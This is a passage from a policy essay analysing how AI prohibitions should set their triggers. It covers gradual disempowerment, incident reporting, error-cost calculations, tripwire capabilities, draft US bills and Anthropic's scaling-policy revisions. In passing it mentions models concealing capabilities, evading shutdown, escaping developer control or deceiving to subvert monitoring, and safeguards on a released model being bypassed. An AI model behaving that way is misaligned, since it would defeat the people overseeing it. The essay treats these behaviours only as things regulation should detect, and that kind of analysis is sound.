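The last possibility is a danger that nobody thought to test for. Earlier refrigerants were flammable or toxic, so around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither flammable nor very toxic. More than 40 years passed before Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland showed that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. AI developers' frameworks have also left out risks that the companies later came to consider serious. In 2025, several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication, according to the International AI Safety Report.

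### Slow accumulation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no attack and no sudden jump in ability. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions depend on their work. Companies need employees, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who could refuse an order.

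If AI does this work more cheaply, the institutions have less reason to look after people, who also lose the income and bargaining power that gave their choices influence. Companies and countries that insist on human labour fall behind their competitors, so the process continues. Losses in one area then spread to others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less to fear from its citizens. In the worst case, people can no longer get enough resources to survive.

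As partial evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier" states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Pensioners in rich democracies also keep a good deal of political power, though most do no paid work. These cases suggest that elections can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. They aren't conclusive, because pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and no government has yet been able to do without the labour of both groups.

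*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. Accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, mass unemployment and the loss of rights. It ends in collapse, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account the economy might keep growing while serving people less and less.

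The accumulative argument depends less on the number of disruptions than on whether society recovers between them. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, AI-related damage lowers this limit by 5 units a year, and repairs restore 3. After 20 years the limit is 60, and a shock of 65, which the society would once have survived, causes a collapse. If repairs restore 5 units a year instead, the limit stays at 100 and the same shock does no lasting damage.

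In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the opposition that would slow or reverse it. The lawsuits against OpenAI and the proposed bans on superintelligence are early examples. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who address the objection that people would notice and coordinate. They reply that resistance requires sacrifices and can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state shares out the profits of AI, citizens become dependent on the state. Neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong resistance would be compared with competitive pressure. Jedlička also expects the conflict over AI to be highly disruptive in itself.

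Observable evidence could count against either account. If AI took over much of the economy's work while households kept their share of income and governments remained as responsive to voters as before, that would be strong evidence against the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The opposite pattern would support the claim but not prove it, since labour's share of income can fall for other reasons. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking that share, AI's own share of the economy, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they do not say what level of any measure would be dangerous. Evidence that institutions fully recovered after each AI-related disruption would count against Kasirzadeh's account.

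Kulveit and colleagues say that no single transformative advance in capability is necessary, but their argument depends on AI outcompeting people in almost every role. A ban on systems that beat humans at most tasks, like the first limb of the Sanders–Casar bill, could therefore stop one version of this future, but it would not stop many narrow systems from each replacing people in one occupation.

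### Which misses count

Supporters of a prohibition can reply that they never meant it to stop sexual deepfakes or bad medical advice, just as a ban on nerve agents is not meant to stop stabbings. This is a good reply, because a rule against catastrophes is under-inclusive only if it misses harms that reach its stated threshold. Nearly all recorded incidents fall far below even California's fairly low threshold, so they may justify other laws, but they don't show that the list of capabilities is wrong.

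The drafter still has to defend the bar for catastrophe. Suppose that each year chatbots caused the deaths of one in 5,000 of the 500,000 people in OpenAI's estimate. Those 100 deaths would be twice the casualty figure in SB 53, but the law would not count them because they did not happen in a single incident. Someone who counts only a million deaths as a catastrophe would also disregard them, since reaching that total would take 10,000 years.

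The table covers only the size of the harm. SB 53 also requires particular kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a weapon, which would exclude many failures of ordinary systems.

| Route to harm | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in one incident | More than a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Modest capability at great scale | Unlikely, unless the rule adds up separate cases | Very unlikely |
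| Ordinary system in a critical role | Yes; simple flight software has done it | Possible if the role is in nuclear command |
| Many systems interacting | Plausible | Possible through military escalation |
| Several capabilities combined | Plausible | Possible through weapons |
| Slow accumulation | Poor fit, since there may be no single incident | Yes, if the argument is right |
| A capability nobody listed | Unknown | Unknown |

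Ordinary systems in critical roles are the best-supported exception to the reply, although the evidence comes from older software. No one has observed slow accumulation, but it remains a possible exception because its harm could be so large. Interaction and combination remain plausible mechanisms with few examples so far.

Recorded incidents are of little help in ranking these possibilities. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that part of the rise in recorded incidents reflects greater media attention. Companies know about more incidents, but according to the AI Incident Database, documenting a harm can expose them to lawsuits. Judgements of severity are also unreliable. When two experts rated ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement on severity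 was only 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even a complete and accurate record of harms would consist mostly of frequent, smaller ones. No AI catastrophe has killed a million people in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If the risk had been constant, those four years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 0.75 such catastrophes a year (3 divided by 4, as for trials with no failures). The risk has probably changed, though, because the systems and the jobs people give them have changed a great deal.

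### Measures beyond the list

A drafter can cover ordinary systems by regulating what people use them for. Participants in The Future Society's meeting proposed forbidding AI systems that can launch nuclear weapons on their own, and letting AI recommend actions in critical infrastructure but requiring human approval to carry them out. These rules would apply however capable the system is. The EU's AI Act already regulates many uses. For the MIT AI Risk Repository, a language model classified 5% of recorded incidents as prohibited under the Act and 26% as high-risk, but these figures are rough because the repository's pilot found this the hardest task for such models. Human approval can become a formality when an official signs off on hundreds of recommendations a day, and rules for hospitals won't stop patients from asking a chatbot about medicine at home.

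Incident reporting can reveal gaps before they lead to catastrophe, if the duty to report begins early enough. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 and the AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, a theft of model weights must be reported only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. They would require immediate reports of events such as stolen weights or help with weapons, just as countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. They would also have regulators review near misses and group together incidents that share a cause, as EU rules for financial companies already do.

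Continuing harms need a different trigger because they have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal rate and a tolerance. If 10 in every 100,000 users usually show signs of a crisis after long conversations, and the tolerance is 12, a rise to 15 would require a report. Developers would first have to agree on what counts as a crisis. The researchers tried their full framework on ten cases, escalating five, issuing lower-level alerts for two and discarding three. The trial was small and run by the framework's designers, and other assessors might reach different verdicts.

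Reporting probably has to be compulsory, since developers see most of the warning signs and have the least reason to publicise them. The voluntary agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, covers only national security and public safety risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A pattern of mental health crises might therefore never qualify for reporting under the agreement.

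The law should also require periodic reviews of the list, with an extra one after any severe incident or near miss that no trigger preceded. Reviewers from outside the companies could use the new reports to work back from harms again. These reviews would help most with dangers that cause small accidents before large ones, and would do little about a danger whose first visible sign is the catastrophe.

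A catch-all ban on "any other capability that could cause catastrophic harm" would be hard to comply with, because developers cannot test for an ability that nobody has named, and a criminal law that vague would give them little idea of what it forbids. A catch-all works better as a duty to notify the regulator, and to delay release for a fixed period, when a developer finds an unlisted ability with a plausible path to catastrophe. Even that duty would not cover gradual disempowerment, in which every system might be harmless by itself and every company might obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies such as taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own and stronger democratic institutions, which a list of forbidden capabilities cannot provide.

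## Choosing the trigger: error costs and combined conditions

Most changes to a prohibition's trigger reduce the number of harmless systems it bans but increase the number of harmful ones it misses, or the reverse. A drafter therefore has to decide how many harmless systems it is worth banning to stop one harmful one.

### The decision rule

Let H be the loss that a regulator avoids by banning a harmful system, which is the damage the system would have done minus any benefits it would have brought. Let B be the loss from banning a harmless system, and let p be the probability that a system meeting the trigger is harmful. Banning such a system avoids an expected loss of pH and causes an expected loss of (1 − p)B. The ban pays when pH is larger than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

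p > B / (B + H)

If H is 99 times B, a ban is worthwhile once p exceeds 1%. A regulator who waited until a catastrophe was more likely than not would be using a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the losses H and B are equal.

Suppose developers build 1,000 systems, 10 of which would cause a catastrophe. A capability test flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 harmless systems, and all 108 are banned. Only 8.3% of the banned systems are harmful, but the ban is still better than no ban if the harm from one catastrophe (H) is more than 11 times the benefit lost by banning one harmless system (B).

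The drafter could add a second condition, so that the ban applies only to systems that also lack adequate safeguards. Suppose one of the 9 harmful systems now escapes the ban because its safeguards look better than they are, and four-fifths of the 99 harmless systems escape because their safeguards work. The narrower rule then bans 8 harmful systems and, on average, 19.8 harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful systems banned | Harmless systems banned | Harmful share of banned systems | Best rule when H is |
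|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0 | 0 | – | Below about 2.5B |
| Capability without adequate safeguards | 8 | 19.8 | 28.8% | About 2.5B to 79B |
| Capability alone | 9 | 99 | 8.3% | About 79B to 891B |
| Ban everything | 10 | 990 | 1% | Above 891B |

The boundaries in the last column come from comparing each rule with the next broader one. Dropping the safeguards condition stops one more harmful system but bans 79.2 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only when H exceeds 79.2B. Extending the ban to all 1,000 systems stops the last harmful one but bans 891 more harmless ones.

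A rule can be better than no ban but worse than an available alternative. If H is 50B, the capability trigger produces a net gain of 351B (9 × 50 − 99), while the combined trigger produces about 380B (8 × 50 − 19.8). Supporters of a broad ban often compare it only with no ban, which is easier to beat than the combined trigger.

The results also depend heavily on how rare harmful systems are. If only 1 system in 1,000 is harmful and the test is as accurate as before, the trigger bans an average of 0.9 harmful systems and 99.9 harmless ones per 1,000. H must then exceed 111B, rather than 11B, for the capability trigger to be better than no ban. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, because most positive results are false alarms even with a good test.

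### The inputs nobody knows

No system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody knows how many in 1,000 would, or whether a capability test would pick out 9 in 10 of the harmful ones or only 4 in 10. Testers can count the systems that meet a trigger, but they can't tell how many of those are harmful. B is easier to estimate for uses that already exist. H could be anything from the $1 billion in California's statute to the value of everyone's future. People who put it near the top of that range will favour very broad bans even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

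The example also treats B as fixed, but B depends on which alternatives remain. If a rule bans 108 systems, most users can switch to one of the other 892, but if it bans all 1,000, they have no alternative. The average loss per system is then much larger, so a total ban needs an even higher H than the table shows.

H shrinks if a ban doesn't stop the harm. If half of the banned harmful systems would appear anyway in a country without the rule, a ban avoids only half the loss on average, and every boundary in the table doubles. The capability trigger would then be better than no ban only if H exceeded 22B.

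Developers may also learn to make weak safeguards look adequate. If the combined trigger then stopped 5 harmful systems instead of 8, the capability trigger would become the better rule at about 20B instead of 79B. The case for a safeguards condition therefore depends on how well someone can check them.

In this example, a drafter may need only rough figures to choose a rule. The combined trigger is the best of these rules across a range in which the largest value of H is about 32 times the smallest, so an estimate of H could be several times too high or too low without changing the choice.

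### Capability alone

Real proposals differ mainly in what officials have to show before they can act.

| Trigger | What officials must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | The system can do something on the list | It bans systems whose safeguards work |
| Capability without adequate safeguards | The system has the capability, and its safeguards are too weak | Every safeguard has flaws, so "adequate" is hard to define |
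| Estimated risk | The probability of catastrophic harm is above a limit | Estimates are unreliable and easy to push down |
| Imminent or actual harm | A catastrophe is close, or some harm has already occurred | It may come too late |

A capability trigger is easiest to justify when its consequence is mild, because little is then lost when it catches a harmless system. On 2 June 2026, the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, a model qualifies by meeting certain benchmarks, which the government had yet to develop and may keep classified. If a harmless system would be useful for two years, a 30-day delay loses about 4% of its value. In the example, even if the review led to only a third of the harmful systems it covered being stopped, it would be worthwhile once H exceeded about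 1.4 times B, where B is the loss from a full ban.

If the benchmarks are classified, a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will qualify. That is tolerable for a voluntary review, but it would be unfair in a criminal law.

A ban on capability alone needs a much more selective list. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the fullest account of how to choose one. "Tripwires" are capabilities that would require a developer to have strong safeguards in place, and to delay its work if it did not. They are therefore capability thresholds and not red lines. Karnofsky looks for capabilities that meet five criteria:

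- There is a plausible account of how a widely available model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could take difficult safeguards, such as protecting the model from theft by a government. If a cheap fix would work, developers can simply apply it.
- Without those safeguards, there is a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion.
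- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run for the capability.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The third criterion follows the same reasoning as the decision rule. In principle, Karnofsky wants the reduction in expected damage to outweigh the safeguards' drawbacks, including delays to useful AI. This excludes some capabilities that sound alarming. Great skill at fraud, for example, might not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents and could limit the damage before it became catastrophic. Drafters would do well to check how quickly victims can respond, a factor that rarely appears in the lists of red lines.

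Six capabilities remain as candidates: advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon, strengthening a state's programme for such weapons, making professional persuasion far cheaper, raising a middling state's cyber forces to the level of the best, greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws, and automating AI research. Karnofsky thinks the case for the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker than the case for some of the others, and expects further analysis to change the list. The six do not include self-replication or deception, which are both on the IDAIS list, although evasion of oversight is a possible addition.

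In the limit eval for the first tripwire, novices would attempt a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon, some with the model and some without it. The Active Site trial came fairly close to this design. A model that passed such a test might still be unable to increase the danger in the real world, but no remaining practical test could show this. Karnofsky argues that a developer should then assume the capability may well be present. Cheaper tests are useful mainly when a model fails them, provided that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass the cheaper test.

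Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through that marriage, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers would generally prefer a short list of tripwires to a long one, so a drafter should look for independent support before leaving a capability off the list.

A drafter who wants to turn a tripwire into a red line also has to strengthen the second criterion. They have to show that no available safeguards would reduce the risk sufficiently, not just that safeguards would be difficult.

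### Capability without adequate safeguards

The US government came close to using this trigger in June 2026. Officials had found that people could bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 12 June, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

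Anthropic called the order disproportionate and warned that the same approach could stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is real. In 2024, Karnofsky described getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably as an unsolved problem. If a single successful jailbreak is enough for safeguards to count as inadequate, nearly every capable model will meet both conditions. In the worked example, the combined trigger would then ban the same 99 harmless systems as the capability trigger alone.

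The law therefore needs a measure of how weak the safeguards are. The measure could include how many hours an expert needs to bypass them, whether the method works for one question or for all questions, and how quickly the developer notices. A prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot to bypass all its safeguards is far more dangerous than a method that takes a specialist 200 hours and gets one answer before the developer closes the account. There is no agreed standard for this measure. In the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts broadly agreed that it was still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities.

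Drafters also have to decide who has the burden of proof. Under an approval system, such as the charters in the Sanders–Casar bill, a developer has to persuade officials before it builds or sells an advanced system, so the system stays off the market while its safety is uncertain. If the government instead has to prove that safeguards are inadequate, the system stays available in the meantime. Approval makes more sense when H is very large compared with B, because a mistaken delay then does much less harm than a mistaken release.

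### Estimated risk

A limit on risk is the most direct design, because B/(B + H) is already a limit on probability. Other industries use such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public's yearly chance of death from it is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million.

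Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in such limits for AI. A developer that applies the same limit to different dangers can spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. It can change its safeguards as better ones appear, since the limit does not prescribe any. If it commits to a limit beforehand, it will find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

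The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI nearly as precisely as aviation engineers can estimate the risks of flying, using records of how often parts fail. The ransomware forecasts by Murray and colleagues, for example, have very wide ranges. A risk limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Somebody must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safeguards and how to treat uncertainty, and these decisions depend on values as well as facts.

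Koessler and colleagues would therefore convert risk limits into capability limits, as in the earlier example of the four-step attack, and base decisions mainly on those. They would use training compute only as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look. They want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them automatically, at least until the estimates improve. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk limits.

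The decision rule can supply the risk limit. If H is 100B, that limit is about 1%. Suppose that analysts estimate the probability of catastrophe from models that complete different shares of a simulated attack:

| Share of the simulated attack completed | Estimated probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 2% |

If we draw a straight line between the last two rows, a model reaches the 1% limit when it completes about 57% of the attack. A cautious drafter might set the trigger at 50%. But if the analysts' estimates are five times too low, the trigger should be 20%.

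The uncertainty about risk remains after the conversion, hidden in the choice of capability limit. The method is still an improvement, because regulators can argue about the estimates in public before any particular product depends on the answer. If the limit were stated directly as a risk, they would have to repeat the argument for every release, usually with a developer who has the most information and the most to lose.

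Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) includes a version of the risk trigger. Under one option, an agency could act if a developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that the developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, "even taking active safeguards into account". The agency could also act if the required assessments were missing or the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access. Remedies would range from fines to limits on models already in use. The framework gives no figure for a "significant" risk.

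The framework also offers ways to restrain the agency, one of which would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could then act on a suspected danger only if the developer or an evaluator had reported it, or if their assessment was defective. This would depend heavily on the evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies might seek out the most lenient ones. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Without an arrangement like this, the restraint would leave the decision largely to the companies.

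### Imminent or actual harm

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The threatened harm would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) adds that officials would have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe.

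Under this draft, the government could act before anyone died, because the test covers threatened harm. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "imminent". Suppose a group spends three months using a model to plan a biological attack, then three months preparing it in a laboratory, and police find out in the last week. The harm is now imminent, and a court could block the model within a day, but this would not stop the attack because the group already has the model's advice. An order could do more against a model that was carrying out a cyberattack itself, provided nobody had copied the model elsewhere.

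Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also objects to the court procedure. The judge would give no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the decision rule's terms, the draft includes B but omits H. If H were zero, no probability short of certainty could justify a ban. A sensible judge who had just found a catastrophe imminent would surely weigh that harm anyway, but the statute should explicitly require it.

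Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the aim was to let Commerce, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". This combined trigger is considerably broader than the one in the draft, which also requires imminence. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it should. The casualty and damage figures came from Californian law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them.

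The June order against Fable 5 lends some support to the worry about abuse, since it removed two products from the world market within hours. Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks the government already blocks first and argues later, without a proper procedure, and that a formal blocking power open to quick challenge in court would be better. He rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace and chemical hazards because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

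Under the decision rule, the evidence required could depend on how long a block lasts, which would address much of both concerns. A short block does little harm if it proves mistaken, so officials could impose one on fairly weak evidence. A long block can do more, so it should require stronger evidence, tested in court. Anthropic's June framework mentions a similar approach for imminent risks, in which temporary measures lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. The rule only works, though, if officials cannot renew a short block indefinitely on the same evidence.

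The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled in July 2026, has a wider set of triggers. According to Politico, it would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. Possible triggers include a model's attempts to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown, conduct that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and a loss of control. The bill would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power by companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

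The thresholds in Anthropic's draft apply to a catastrophe that officials expect, while the 10-death and $100 million thresholds in the Kill Switch Act apply to harm that has already happened. The Act's lower thresholds therefore don't always lead to earlier action. If officials foresaw an attack that would kill 500 people, Anthropic's draft could apply before anyone died, but the Act's casualty trigger could not.

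Its trigger for concealment and evasion could apply before any harm, and is based more on a model's behaviour than on its capabilities. Like the IDAIS line on deception, it would miss the models most skilled at concealment. It could also cover a model that hid something only because testers had provoked it. Anthropic's framework has useful wording for this problem. Its definition of incidents that developers must report covers deception used to subvert a developer's controls or monitoring, outside tests designed to elicit it, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

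Triggers based on actual harm have the advantage of strong evidence. Suppose that in the worked example, 4 of the 10 harmful systems cause a smaller accident before the catastrophe, and only 1 harmless system causes a similar accident. Banning those 5 systems beats no ban when H exceeds 0.25B, ignoring the cost of the accidents themselves. But the other 6 harmful systems give no warning. Once H exceeds about 4.7B, it is better to ban systems that have both the capability and inadequate safeguards, because that rule stops 8 harmful systems instead of 4.

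### Joining triggers with "and" or "or"

A drafter can combine triggers. Joining two conditions with "and" narrows a rule, as the safeguards condition did, while joining them with "or" widens it. Widening the rule can be worthwhile if the second trigger stops systems that the first one misses.

In the example, the combined trigger misses 2 harmful systems. Suppose one of them causes a smaller accident first, and the law also bans any system after such an accident. If this adds 1 harmless system to the ban, the law now stops 9 harmful systems and bans 20.8 harmless ones. The capability trigger also stops 9 harmful systems, but it bans 99 harmless ones. Adding the accident trigger is therefore much better than dropping the safeguards condition, as long as the accident is small and officials act before the larger harm.

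The result depends on the two triggers failing for different reasons. If developers hide both weak safeguards and accidents, the same systems may escape both triggers. The trigger's accuracy therefore depends partly on compulsory incident reporting and independent checks of safeguards, and a drafter who cannot secure these has a better reason to use capability alone.

### Which triggers experts favoured

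Schuett and colleagues asked the experts in their survey to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for several that are relevant to choosing a trigger.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should show when more safeguards are needed | 1.21 |
| Red lines should determine whether to shut down or withdraw a deployed system | 1.07 |
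| Red lines should determine whether to pause development | 0.93 |
| Developers should pause if they cross a capability threshold and cannot provide adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to deploy a system | 0.79 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no deployment | 0.00 |

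Support for a pause was higher when the statement specified that adequate safeguards were impossible, which fits the case for a combined trigger. The comparison is imperfect, because that statement also covered deployment and the pause it described would last only until the system was back under the threshold. Support for pausing at red lines is less informative than it looks, because a red line applies whatever the safeguards, and anyone who accepts that one exists has little reason to let development continue past it. People who support such a pause could still disagree completely about which capabilities should be red lines.

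The statement about pausing development at a capability threshold was the second most divisive of the 98, with a standard deviation of 0.958, and 21.7% of participants neither agreed nor disagreed with it. The most divisive statement was that some thresholds should depend on training compute, at 0.97. The next most divisive concerned separate thresholds for open models, whether AI companies should have the main responsibility for safeguards, and whether auditors without accreditation could check compliance. These divisions were moderate, since ratings spread evenly across the five options would have a standard deviation of about 1.41.

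Participants' views differed by sector on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, a question that matters for Koessler and colleagues' advice. Those outside the private sector tended to agree, averaging 0.70, while those in it averaged −0.08. Participants of all kinds strongly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that included both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected.

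The survey is weak evidence for adopting thresholds at all, because Schuett and colleagues never directly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. Participants also answered in September and October 2024, almost two years before the break-ins of July 2026.

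## Revising the trigger after models cross it

A trigger that balances these errors well when a law passes may balance them badly two years later, because the link between a capability and harm changes. Defenders learn to stop more attacks. The capability also spreads to cheap models and to open ones that anyone can download, so attackers can do more without the newest system.

Suppose that 2 successful attacks would happen each year without a certain model and 10 with it, so a ban prevents 8. Two years later, free models have raised the number of attacks without the banned model from 2 to 7, but better defences stop half of all attacks. There would now be 3.5 attacks a year with the ban and 5 without the ban, so it prevents only 1.5. If hospitals have come to need the model, the trigger is probably too strict. The world is still more dangerous than it was, because even with the ban there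 are 3.5 attacks a year instead of 2.

The choice of baseline can hide that last fact. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, measures how much a model helps with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline stops a developer from excusing each model by pointing to the previous one, but nearly every model, including free ones, will eventually exceed it. A regulator could use the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous a capability is, and a current one to judge how much harm a ban still prevents.

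As technology gets cheaper, a limit can also start to cover ordinary products. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, exceeded American export limits meant for high-performance machines, and the government soon raised the limits.

The link between capability and harm can also strengthen. An unchanged model becomes more dangerous if somebody writes better software for it or customers give it wider access. Drafters therefore need a procedure for tightening the trigger as well as loosening it.

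### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, proposes a strategy based on how AI capabilities spread. Only a few developers can afford to build the first model with a new capability, but the cost then falls until a great many people can have a model with the same capability. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that keeping a capability scarce indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive control over computing, and that governments should use the buffer to prepare for when it is common.

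The buffer can be short. In the replication test that Air and colleagues published in May 2026, the open model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released six months earlier. The samples were small, but an open model seems to have reached that level of skill in about half a year. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar "defender's window" in cybersecurity, when defenders have an advantage that may be temporary.

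A prohibition's possible benefits within the buffer depend on what it forbids. Suppose open models would match a new capability nine months after it appears, but defenders need 15 months to prepare, leaving them exposed for six months. A ban on wide release that covered every developer could hold the open models back for those six months while vetted defenders worked with the capability. After that, the ban would prevent much less harm but be just as burdensome.

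A ban on building the capability would delay its first appearance, giving people time for precautions that don't require the system, such as screening DNA orders. But it might not lengthen the buffer between the first system and its copies. Computing would be cheaper by the time somebody built the system, so copies might follow sooner, and defenders would have had no such system to practise on.

All of this assumes that a defence exists. Software companies can patch a flaw within months, but nobody can promise a vaccine for an unknown pathogen that quickly. If defenders need ten years and the buffer lasts one, preparation alone leaves nine years of exposure, and the case for a lasting ban is much stronger.

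### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Models from two companies have reached, or come close to, capability thresholds that the companies set themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first of its kind from an AI company. It defined capability levels, required protections for each, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections for that level were ready.

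*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how this commitment changed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The pause was conditional long before Anthropic dropped it, although many people had understood it as binding.

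Under the policy, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. About a week before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that applied. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the change excluded sophisticated insiders in general.

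A threshold for AI research caused more trouble. It applied to any model that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with one that covers only a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The company had previously used that measure for a higher threshold.

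| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required protections not ready | Pause, with an exception for competitors' conduct | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by leading states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Reporting | Mainly documents on individual models | A report on overall and added risk every three to six months |
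| Preparing for stronger models | Broad standards for future levels | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic gave two main reasons, according to Williams and Freund. If it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old design had also given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger very costly protections or a pause. A prohibition would create a stronger incentive of the same kind.

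The existing protections stayed in place. Anthropic also promised to try to match competitors' protections if they were more effective and no more costly. But it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In April 2026 it said it had met two roadmap goals, launching ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report, neither of which makes a model safer by itself. Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, the latest as of July, took effect on 26 May and revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

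### OpenAI's Astra

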